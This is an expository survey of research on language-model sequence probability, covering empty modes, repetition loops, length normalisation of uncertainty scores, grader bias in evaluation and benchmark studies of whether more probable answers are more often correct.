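Some empty translations result from label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately distorts a model's probabilities by keeping a little on every token in the vocabulary, including the end marker at the very first position. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports exact searches for the most probable translations under English–German models trained in different ways. The most probable translation was empty for 64.7% of sentences with the standard model, but for only 34.85% when the model was trained without label smoothing.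 BLEU under beam search barely changed, from 27.2 to 26.8, so the usual way of evaluating translations would not have revealed the difference.

### How a perfect model can have a worthless mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that language models would still have bad modes even if they learned their training distribution perfectly. Suppose 1% of the replies in the training data are blank because of faulty records, and the other 99% are good replies spread evenly over 5,000 different texts. A model that matches this distribution perfectly gives each good reply a probability of 0.99/5,000, or about 0.02%. The blank reply, at 1%, is about 50 times as probable as any of them. Sampling from the model therefore produces a good reply 99% of the time, but searching for the most probable reply always returns the blank one.

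A blank reply is the most probable output whenever the number of equally likely good replies exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of blanks. At 1%, that threshold is 99 replies. At one in a million, it is 999,999, which is still small for anything longer than a sentence, because each choice of wording multiplies the number of acceptable texts. Yoshida and colleagues consider a case with ten equally likely bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 good translations, the most probable output is still a good one as long as less than a third of the data is bad. For a scientific paper with 2^100 possible good abstracts, the bad share must stay below 7.9 × 10^−30, which no real dataset achieves.

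Searching for the most probable text removes errors that take many forms and amplifies an error that always takes the same form. If each word of a 100-word story independently has a 10% chance of being misspelled, samples from a perfect model of such stories contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for each word. Krestnikov found the same contrast in small models between random mistakes in mathematics and mistakes that follow one false rule.

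Yoshida and colleagues tested the argument on real models by extending exact search to LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and the other two are versions of it that other developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Prompts | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese sentences to translate | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | 1,571 stories missing their last sentence | 28.7% |
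| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same 1,000 instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same 1,000 instructions | 7.7% |

If the argument is right, empty modes should become more common as the number of good replies grows, even if the empty reply itself doesn't become more probable. In translation, as predicted, longer source sentences had empty modes more often, even though the average probability of an empty translation fell with length. This happened because the probability of any particular good translation fell much faster. The three LLaMA models showed a similar pattern.

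The results for Alpaca and Guanaco also fit. Every example in their additional training data contained a full reply, and the average probability of an empty reply fell from 1.1 × 10^−4 in LLaMA to 1.8 × 10^−5 in Alpaca and 2.5 × 10^−6 in Guanaco. Open-ended requests still tended to produce empty modes. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning that there was no output. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt.

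Yan and colleagues also found that the share of empty modes dropped to 0.93% when they added training data in which a model had translated the source sentences. They suggest that this happened because the model became more confident. Machine translations usually vary less than human ones, so the probability would have been split among fewer good translations, as the bad-mode argument requires.

The argument does not rule out errors in real models, and Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that it does. The story data was clean, yet the GPT-2 model gave an empty ending a probability of four or five in 10,000, which they describe as definite model error. Label smoothing or patterns left over from earlier training can give an empty reply a small probability, and that can be enough to make it the most probable output when the rest of the probability is spread across many good replies.

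### Removing the bad modes

If a few bad outputs are each more probable than any of the many good ones, excluding the bad ones should make the most probable remaining output a good one. Yoshida and colleagues first did this by fixing the length, so that the search returned the most probable text of exactly 8 tokens, for example, or 12. The results were fluent and relevant once the length allowed a complete sentence. All 30 of the story endings they inspected, picked at random, were grammatical and fitted the story. Excluding empty text did not make loops the most probable output.

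These exact searches went no further than 12 tokens, where loops have little room to develop. Stahlberg and Byrne had got a less encouraging result when they set only a minimum length, a quarter of the source's. The modes then clustered at roughly a third to a half of the source's length, as one would expect if short texts keep their advantage and the search can choose among lengths. When they instead fixed the length to match the human translation, exact search reached a BLEU of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They could complete that search for only 48.3% of the test set, presumably the easier part, but on those sentences the most probable translation of the right length was good.

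Fixing the length would not have prevented copied prompts and similar faults in LLaMA-7B's output. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from a partial reply whether the finished one would be good, and used it to guide a beam search. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided reply in 55.0% of cases and the ordinary beam search reply in 30.5%, with the rest tied. LLaMA-7B is a base model with no training in following instructions, so its more probable texts evidently included good replies.

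This second test is weaker evidence for the bad-mode argument than the first. The classifier learned from the scores of a reward model, a program trained to rate replies, and the cut-off for a good reply excluded 82.4% of the training examples. A filter that strict selects directly for quality as well as removing blanks and copies, so some of the improvement must come from the reward model's scores and not from LLaMA's probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues call the experiment suggestive.

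### What readers think of probable text

Samples rarely include the most probable text, so the way quality varies among less probable texts matters more in practice. To measure this, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations on a five-point scale. They chose continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities. All were 30 tokens long, so none could be more probable just because it was shorter.

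Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 (−1.94 per token, or a perplexity of 7), then fell. For example, after an opening about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 copied the opening word for word.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five continuations, and raters in a follow-up check agreed weakly (0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Using one peak for all prompts is also a simplification. Zhang and colleagues estimated that texts above it have a total probability of less than 0.5%, but for some prompts nearly half the samples were above it.

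In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired continuations that had the same sequence probability, one from plain sampling and the other from a method that favours probable tokens at each step. Raters clearly preferred the second kind at one common setting of the method, but the differences at other settings were less clear. Two texts of equal length and probability can therefore differ systematically in quality. A text with one very surprising word may have the same probability as a text with several mildly surprising ones, but readers are unlikely to find them equally good.

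Meister and colleagues offer an explanation for the peak. People write to convey information, and readers find text dull if it is too predictable and hard to follow if it is too surprising. Good text should therefore have a log-probability near the average for the model's own samples, like the typical sequences of coin flips described earlier. To test this, they had a version of GPT-2 write stories and BART summarise news articles, using several decoding methods. Five people rated each text, with 200 texts per method and task and more than 3,000 in total, all in English. For each prompt, the researchers also drew 100 samples to estimate the mean and spread of the model's log-probabilities.

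For stories, the human-written text and the three best-rated machine texts fell within one standard deviation of that average significantly more often than the model's own samples did. The worst-rated texts were mostly too probable. The results were similar after dividing by length, so differences in length alone don't explain them.

Part of this finding follows from how language models are trained. A model that predicts human writing well gives it about the same average log-probability as its own samples, regardless of how readers judge the writing. The ratings of machine text are more informative, but the decoding method confounds them. Most of the very probable texts came from greedy or beam search, so readers may have disliked the repetitive loops those methods produce more than high probability itself.

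### Loops in newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now very old. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied 16 newer ones from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model short openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message. They sampled 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each model, 256,000 in total.

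A text counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of these cases, the loop continued until the text reached the token limit. The models had usually written thousands of characters of normal text before the loop began (6,922 on average for GPT-OSS).

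Once a loop had started, it rarely stopped, which suggests that the self-reinforcing repetition Holtzman and colleagues measured in GPT-2 persists in much larger models. The loops arose under ordinary sampling, with no search for probable text. The rates are not comparable with those for GPT-2, because the texts could be twenty times as long and the definition of repetition differs. They also overstate how often users see loops, since chatbots normally receive the formatting that Kwon and Zou removed. With that formatting, the models often just asked briefly what the user wanted.

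Sampling cannot show whether these models still have empty modes. An empty reply with Guanaco's average probability of 2.5 × 10^−6 would turn up about once in 400,000 samples, and it could still be the mode. The large drop from LLaMA to Guanaco suggests that post-training makes empty modes rarer. Post-training can also concentrate probability on a single reply, as with the chatbots that answered "heads" every time, and if one good reply has a probability of 0.9, no blank or copied text can be more probable.

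### From readable text to true answers

These experiments don't directly test whether the most probable text is true. An empty reply is neither true nor false, and a loop can repeat a true sentence. The raters in the GPT-2 experiments judged how well a text read, and readers don't generally expect stories to be accurate. Translation comes closer to a test of truth, because a fluent translation can still get the meaning wrong.

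Yan and colleagues also compared a model's ranking of translations by probability with a ranking by COMET, an automatic quality measure that agrees fairly well with human judges. The model's ranking was hardly better than chance among the ten most probable translations of a sentence, but clearly better among 200 translations sampled at random. The top ten are a hard test, since their probabilities may differ very little and many are likely to be cut short. But the contrast shows that a model's probabilities can be useless for choosing among its most probable texts and still be informative about quality across the texts it would normally produce.

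Someone who uses sequence probability to check answers is usually in the second situation. They compare a few complete answers that a model or a person has already written, and the empty reply isn't one of them. The danger grows if they generate many candidates and keep the most probable, because that moves the choice towards the top of the model's probability range.

Questions with one short answer are also less likely to have bad modes, because the right answer has few wordings and most of its probability falls on one of them. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question of this kind, and the mode was an answer to it, though not necessarily a correct one.

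## Length: what the raw sum penalises and what averaging rewards

Each token multiplies the sequence probability by at most 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. This is also why an empty translation can score higher than a good one. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.3. The correct answer is a 20-token sentence, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9. The sentence has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the wrong answer scores higher even though the model gave every token of the correct answer a much higher probability.

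The bias can also affect people's behaviour. *LBR* (2026) warns that recommending items according to the probability of their names encourages providers to choose unnaturally short titles.

The usual remedy is the length-normalised score, the average log-probability per token. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.3 for the wrong answer above and 0.9 for the right one. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge to their training data, uses the average log-probability to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. A more general formula divides the log-probability by the length raised to a power α, so α = 0 gives the raw sum and α = 1 the average. According to *LBR*, an α close to 0 often works best in recommendation but leaves substantial length bias.

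Averaging does not make texts of different lengths fully comparable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that models choosing among category labels still treated long and short labels inconsistently after standard normalisation. Correcting the score of each label as a whole raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to 10%.

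### How padding hides an error

Suppose a wrong claim depends on one token with a probability of 0.1, such as a name, and every other token in the answer has a probability of 0.99. If the answer has 3 tokens, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.46. If it has 20 tokens, the geometric mean is 0.88, although the name's probability is still 0.1. For an answer of n tokens, the average log-probability is ln 0.99 + (ln 0.1 − ln 0.99)/n. As n grows, the effect of the low-probability token shrinks and the geometric mean approaches 0.99.

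Averaging can therefore rank a padded error above a correct answer. If a correct 3-token answer has a probability of 0.8 for each token, its geometric mean is 0.80, which is below the padded error's 0.88. The raw probabilities rank them correctly, with 0.51 for the correct answer and 0.08 for the padded error. Padding lowers the wrong answer's raw probability only from 0.098 to 0.083 because the extra tokens are so predictable. The raw sum penalises length heavily only when the added tokens are uncertain.

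Whether to use the sum or the average depends on what counts as an error. If each token's probability were the chance that it is right given the tokens before it, the product of these probabilities would be the chance that the whole answer has no mistakes. The average is closer to a measure of how frequent mistakes are. One wrong name makes a short factual answer false, but it only slightly lowers the quality of a long translation.

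Some methods instead score a text by its most uncertain token, an option that *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes alongside averaging. Both versions of the wrong answer score 0.1, so padding the answer doesn't raise its score. But a longer text has more chances to contain an unusual word, so this method, like the raw sum, tends to penalise length.

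The geometric mean isn't a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Ten flips of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, each with a probability of 1/1,024 and a geometric mean of 0.5, so these means add up to 512 instead of 1. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean that an answer has an 88% chance of being right, or even of being generated. Adding the scores of several wordings of an answer also no longer gives their total probability.

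Normalised scores are no longer real probabilities, but this may matter more in theory than in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) proposes a method whose mathematical justification partly depends on using real probabilities. Using normalised scores instead made little difference on short answers about images, and the normalised version outperformed every other method tested on a task with long outputs.

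### The cost of the first tokens

Averaging can also make very short texts look surprising. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a study of models that write and grade short stories, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured predictability by the average negative log-probability per token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At first they scored each story with no text before it. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 500 for each token.

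The first tokens of a text have high surprisal when the model has no information about the topic, and this raises the average more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose each token has a surprisal of 2 nats, plus an extra 4.2 for the first token. A one-token text then averages 6.2 nats per token, a ten-token text 2.42 and a 200-token text 2.02. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens. The stories written by their two base models then averaged about 2 nats per token.

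Averaging can still distort scores when the model is answering a prompt. The first tokens of an answer often determine what it is, which makes the rest easy to predict. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Shakespeare" split into the tokens "Shake" and "-speare", where the second is almost certain after the first. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.63. A one-token name with a probability of 0.4 scores only 0.4, although the model is about equally unsure of both names.

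### The case for averaging

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) gives the main argument for averaging. Each token adds uncertainty, so a distribution over long texts can have higher entropy than one over short texts. A fixed cutoff on sequence probability will therefore reject many long outputs just for being long. Malinin and Gales divide total uncertainty by length, which gives what information theorists call a rate.

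They tested this on translation and speech recognition models, combining the predictions of ten or six copies trained from different random starting points. In the first test, they replaced outputs with human references, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly average quality improved. The prediction-rejection ratio scores this from 0 for a random replacement order to 1 for a perfect one. Averaging raised the ratio from 0.31 to 0.47 for English–German translation, and from 0.27 to 0.67 for transcripts of meetings.

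The choice of quality measure probably contributed to these gains. The measure for speech was word error rate, which divides the number of mistakes by the number of words. An average over tokens should predict this better than a sum does. The raw sum might have done better if the measure had been whether a transcript contained any mistake.

The second test used uncertainty to tell unusual inputs from normal ones. Averaging again helped in most cases. For example, the AUROC for detecting English sentences with their words shuffled rose from 0.69 to 0.83. But for French sentences given to the English–German models, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.22. For a related measure, based on the entropy of each token's distribution, it fell from 0.64 to 0.27. Values below 0.5 mean the models were more confident on French input than on English.

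The models had copied the French words into their output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales suggest that the copying is likely to fail somewhere in a long sentence, causing a burst of uncertainty that the raw total preserves but the average dilutes. If so, the copied words act like the padding in the earlier example. Malinin and Gales describe French as the only exception, but their results for German input also show small declines on these two measures, from 0.37 to 0.35 and from 0.45 to 0.41.

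### Weighting the words that matter

One way to prevent dilution is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. If someone asks which planet is known as the Red Planet and a model replies "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only "Mars" answers the question. Bakman and colleagues estimate the importance of each phrase by removing it and using a separate model to check whether the shortened reply gives the same answer. They assign more importance to a phrase the more its removal changes the answer, and divide that importance equally among its tokens. The importances of all the tokens add up to 1.

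The MARS score multiplies the token probabilities after raising each to the power 1/(2L) + u/2, where L is the number of tokens and u is the token's importance. Half of the total weight is spread evenly across the tokens, as in ordinary averaging, and half depends on meaning. If the doubtful name in the padding example had all the importance (u = 1), MARS would be 0.21 for the 3-token answer and 0.30 for the 20-token one. Padding still raises the score, but much less than it raised the geometric mean, which went from 0.46 to 0.88.

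*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier method, TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance alone. It measures how much the meaning changes when each token is removed, divides these values by their sum, and uses the results to weight the tokens' negative log-probabilities. If all the relevance fell on the doubtful name, the score would be equivalent to a probability of 0.1, whatever the length of the sequence.

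Confident padding can hide a model's uncertainty about its answer, but Duan and colleagues were worried about filler that adds unrelated uncertainty. In their example, a model answers a question with "density of an object" and is very uncertain about the word "of". In answers from OPT-13B, an open base model, most tokens added little to the meaning, yet together they accounted for most of the uncertainty.

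Bakman and colleagues tested MARS with five models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Replacing the length-normalised score of the model's answer with MARS raised the AUROC by 2.8 points on average, and by up to 5.8. On 415 medical questions, which often need answers several sentences long, the AUROC rose only from 62.4 to 62.9.

These gains don't show that MARS beats the raw sum, because it was compared only with length-normalised scores. Duan and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it does. Across eight combinations of models and question sets, the AUROC was 0.675 for the raw sum, 0.644 for the average and 0.678 for TokenSAR. TokenSAR's weighting recovered what averaging had lost, but improved on the raw sum by only 0.003.

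### Removing the trend with length

Another approach is to measure how a score changes with length and subtract the trend. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) began by measuring the trend in three open base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B. The tasks were eight sets of translations into English, summaries of BBC articles, and multi-step school mathematics problems. EuroLLM did only the translations.

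The raw sum and the average had opposite length biases. In Llama's translations, uncertainty measured by the raw sum rose with length, with slopes of 0.33 to 0.52 on normalised scales. Measured by the average, it fell with length, with slopes of −0.01 to −0.09. Averaging removed most of the bias in translation but slightly overcorrected. In summaries, it created a larger bias than it removed. The slope went from 0.14 to −0.26 for Llama and from 0.05 to −0.30 for Gemma.

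Vashurin and colleagues correct a score by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracting the prediction from the actual value. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 2 + 0.5n for a translation of n tokens. A 4-token translation with an uncertainty of 5 is 1 above the line, while a 20-token translation with an uncertainty of 9 is 3 below it. The short translation looks more reliable under the raw sum, but the long one looks more reliable after the correction.

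Length should stay in the score where it predicts error. In the mathematics problems, longer solutions were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. For this task and for summaries, where quality rose slightly with length, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a second line to predict quality from length. The corrected uncertainty is u − û − q̂, where u is the original uncertainty, û the uncertainty predicted from length, and q̂ the predicted quality. This restores the part of the trend that reflects quality, but it requires examples with known quality.

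The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Llama before and after the correction. The translation figures are averages over the eight sets, with quality measured by COMET.

| Task | Raw sum, before | Raw sum, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

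In mathematics, the correction barely changed the raw sum, which already penalised long solutions. It helped the average much more, because averaging had made long solutions look more certain even though they were more often wrong.

The translation results rest on the assumption that quality doesn't depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues say that the relationship was not statistically significant in most cases, but their table shows a significant slope in 45 of 72 combinations of model, dataset and quality measure. These slopes are mostly much smaller than those of the raw sum, so the assumption does little harm for the raw sum. But they are often as large as the slopes of the averaged score, so removing that score's whole length trend may discard some information about quality.

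The quality measures may also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports such a bias in metrics that estimate translation quality without a human reference. In human annotations, the ratio of errors to length stays roughly constant as texts get longer, but a metric trained in the usual way did not reproduce this pattern.

Length can help predict whether an output is correct. *UMAS* (2026) proposes an uncertainty score for systems of several language models working together. Across 20 settings, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among outputs of similar length. The proposed score had an AUROC of 0.74 with raw log-probabilities and a lower one with per-token averages, so *UMAS* keeps the raw values. Adding the score to predictions that already used sequence probability and length improved AUROC by about 4 points. This kind of check is needed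 to show that a score measures something besides length.

### When the grader also favours short answers

To measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, researchers must decide which answers are right. Many use automatic graders that compare each answer with a reference. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. It then combines the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence (precision) with the fraction of the reference's words in it (recall) into an F1 score.

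A grader that uses word-overlap F1 penalises complete sentences. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" gets an F1 of 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has perfect recall, but only one of its six words matches, so its F1 is 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the grader marks it wrong. The sentence is also likely to have a lower sequence probability than the single word, so the raw sum appears to detect an error even though the answer is correct.

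Grading errors that depend on length can greatly inflate a score's measured AUROC. Suppose a model gives four answers, one short and right, one long and right, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. A score based only on brevity has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks the long right answer as wrong, only the short right answer counts as correct. It scores higher than both long answers and ties with the short wrong one, so the measured AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

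Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that random grading mistakes are less harmful. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have no connection with the score, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

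If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better score still ranks higher. When grading mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, such as length, the measured AUROC can be too high for one method and too low for another, and more test questions would not fix this.

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 graders on 4 question-answering datasets. They used 4 instruction-trained models of about 7 billion parameters and asked them to answer each question in one brief but complete sentence. Four people also judged each of 450 answers from one of the models.

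The choice of grader changed which uncertainty method appeared best. Length alone looked competitive when graders relied on shared words or numerical representations of meaning, but it came last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders agreed most with human judgements. ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty, but it agreed less with those judgements, and a model can exploit it by listing several answers.

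These findings also weaken the comparison between the raw sum, the average and TokenSAR. Duan and colleagues graded answers by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, which may have inflated the raw sum's lead over the average.

Almost any method can look good if the grader is chosen to suit it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 scores on question answering, including two that measured only length. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several language-model graders and then with whichever grader gave that score its best result.

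| Score | In the top three, averaged graders | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 38% | 69% |
| Average log-probability per token | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 13% | 50% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Even when grades were averaged over several graders, length alone was among the best three methods in 31% of cases, whereas Santilli and colleagues had found it to be the worst method under language-model graders. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length for such a score to use. Language-model graders also make mistakes, and their results vary with the model and the instructions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that averaging over four graders halved this variation, and that using more than about ten added little benefit.

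They also included tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly, such as writing programs that must pass tests or texts that must meet set constraints. They found that dividing by length hurt in almost every setting except detecting inputs with shuffled words, and that weighting tokens by meaning was usually counterproductive. Their question-answering results are more mixed. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread across the groups, reached the top three in 56% of cases with length normalisation and 13% without it.

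Differences in how the tasks penalise mistakes could explain the contrast with the gains in translation and speech recognition. A single wrong line can make a program fail, so a program's score should use the raw sum of log probabilities, in which an unlikely token lowers the score by the same amount however long the program is. Averaging suits long transcripts better because one wrong word barely changes their word error rate.

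## Benchmark studies: are the more probable answers more often right?

On benchmarks with known answers, a model's more probable answers are usually more often right when compared across different questions, at least for post-trained models. But among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones mostly aren't more likely to be right.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, made four comparisons on the same models and benchmarks.

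| Comparison | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions | Model, benchmark, decoding method and its settings | Is the model right more often on questions where its answer is more probable? |
| Across answers to one question | All of these and the question | Are the more probable answers to a question more often right? |
| Across settings of a method | Model, benchmark and decoding method | If a setting makes the output more probable, does accuracy rise? |
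| Across methods | Model and benchmark | Do methods that produce more probable output have higher accuracy? |

The study used 14 small open models (up to about 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, half of them base models and half post-trained. It took up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming), three subjects from MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and IFEval (instruction following, checked by a program). All eight decoding methods favour probable text, some token by token and others over whole texts.

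### Across questions

For each model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability and divided them into ten equal groups. They correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for Qwen3-8B-Base. It was weaker on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and less consistent there for base models. Post-trained models had positive correlations almost everywhere, and the decoding method made little difference.

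On IFEval, base models' more probable replies followed the instructions less often, and the negative correlations were often large. Post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few instructions in training. Their correlations may also be negative because an instruction such as "use no commas" requires unusual text, which a base model gives a low probability.

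Grouping the answers makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps across ten groups, from 41% in the least probable to 59% in the most probable. If the groups' average log-probabilities are also evenly spaced, the ten points lie on a straight line and their correlation is 1. But across individual answers, the correlation between log-probability and correctness is only about 0.11, and the AUROC is 0.57. When Zenn and Geiping calculated rank correlations from individual answers, they found the same pattern across models and benchmarks, though less extreme. The near-perfect correlation for MATH500 therefore measures how steadily accuracy rises with probability, and is little evidence of how well probability separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

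The most probable answers can be unreliable even when accuracy rises steadily with probability. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) reports that a model got 1.0% of answers right in the tenth with the lowest length-normalised scores and 24.1% in the tenth with the highest.

Probability was more informative where models were more accurate. Across all models, methods and benchmarks, accuracy correlated with the grouped correlation, with r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The data points behind these coefficients are not all independent, because results for the same benchmark cluster together and the decoding methods hardly differ. The direction is still plausible, since a model that has learned a subject well is confident mostly about things it has right, while one that hasn't may be just as confident about common mistakes.

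Zenn and Geiping were surprised that post-trained models did better than base models, which researchers usually consider better calibrated. Both can be true because a correlation measures something close to discrimination, and post-training can improve discrimination while harming calibration.

### Easy questions and right answers

A score can separate easy questions from hard ones without helping to choose between answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example in which a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The score is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one.

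If we pool the answers, there are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, however, all ten answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Someone using the score would know to distrust the model on the hard question but couldn't find the one right answer to it.

To test this on real answers, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question using low-temperature sampling, which raises each token probability to a power (here 4) and rescales, so that probable tokens come up more often. For each question, they computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a clearly positive average.

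Chance accounts for some of the spread in these correlations. With 32 answers and no real relationship, their standard deviation would be about 0.18. But the correlations, though they varied widely, tended to be more positive for questions that the model answered correctly more often. This would happen if the most probable texts tended to give the model's most common answer. The correlation would then be positive when that answer was right and negative when it was wrong, and the positive and negative correlations would roughly cancel out over a whole benchmark.

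The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract describes sequence probability as a poor indicator of correctness for answers to the same prompt. Its conclusion first repeats this, then calls probability a useful signal "across samples for a single prompt" if the model is accurate enough on the task. The upward trend with accuracy partly supports the second statement. But the abstract is the better guide, because the standard deviations are large and overlap, and someone choosing between answers usually doesn't know how often the model gets that question right.

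Low-temperature sampling may have weakened these correlations, because it produces mostly high-probability answers. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where probability predicted quality poorly among a model's ten most probable translations but better among random samples.

How well probability tracks correctness may also depend on the length and variety of the answers. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on short statements with fixed wording, such as "The capital of Malta is Valletta" and "The capital of Malta is Brasília". They placed each statement after a premise, in the form "Since..., therefore...", and averaged the negative log-probabilities of its main words. This score separated contradictions from consistent statements with an AUROC between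 0.98 and 1. On sentence pairs written by people, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70.

Much of the success on the fixed statements probably came from comparison with the premise, which gave the true capital in the contradictory pairs, but Qwen3-4B could also separate true from false capitals well without a premise. The same kind of score failed on simple negation. After the premise "John is not in the kitchen", a Llama model still gave "kitchen" the third-highest probability among the possible next words after "John is in the". Recently used words are easy to predict, even in a statement that contradicts the earlier text.

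### Changing the decoding method

Developers can control how a model generates text by choosing a decoding method and its settings. For each method, Zenn and Geiping compared the two most extreme settings they had tried. For example, best-of-N draws N answers and returns the most probable one. They tried N at 8, 16 and 32, so they compared 8 with 32. One extreme almost always produced more probable text than the other. Accuracy rose with probability in about half the cases and fell in the rest.

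Zenn and Geiping then compared each method, at its most accurate setting, with low-temperature sampling. Many methods produced text that was both more probable and more accurate, especially on MATH500. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across all six, even though choosing the best setting in hindsight favoured the alternatives. In the abstract on the conference website, Zenn and Geiping are more positive about methods that sample from the power distribution, writing that their output is often both more probable and more correct than the baseline's.

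Some of the mixed results are probably noise. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods can easily change sign. Beam search is also a poor test of very probable text here, because the software ranks candidates by a length-normalised score, and beam search often returned long answers with a lower total probability than the baseline's.

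### Length, difficulty and the token limit

An answer's raw log-probability is its average log-probability per token times its length in tokens, so it could track correctness only because hard questions lead to long answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely several signals followed the difficulty of competition mathematics problems. The study defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong, and tested eight models on 500 problems from each of two collections.

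| Signal from one model | Rank correlation with difficulty, E2H-AMC | Rank correlation with difficulty, HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy (four models) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Mean token entropy is the expected surprisal at each token, averaged over the solution, so it resembles a length-normalised score. Among problems the model got right, its average correlation with difficulty fell to 0.14, while length's was 0.54. In mathematics, then, length tracks difficulty better than token-level uncertainty does, and the raw sum of surprisals includes both.

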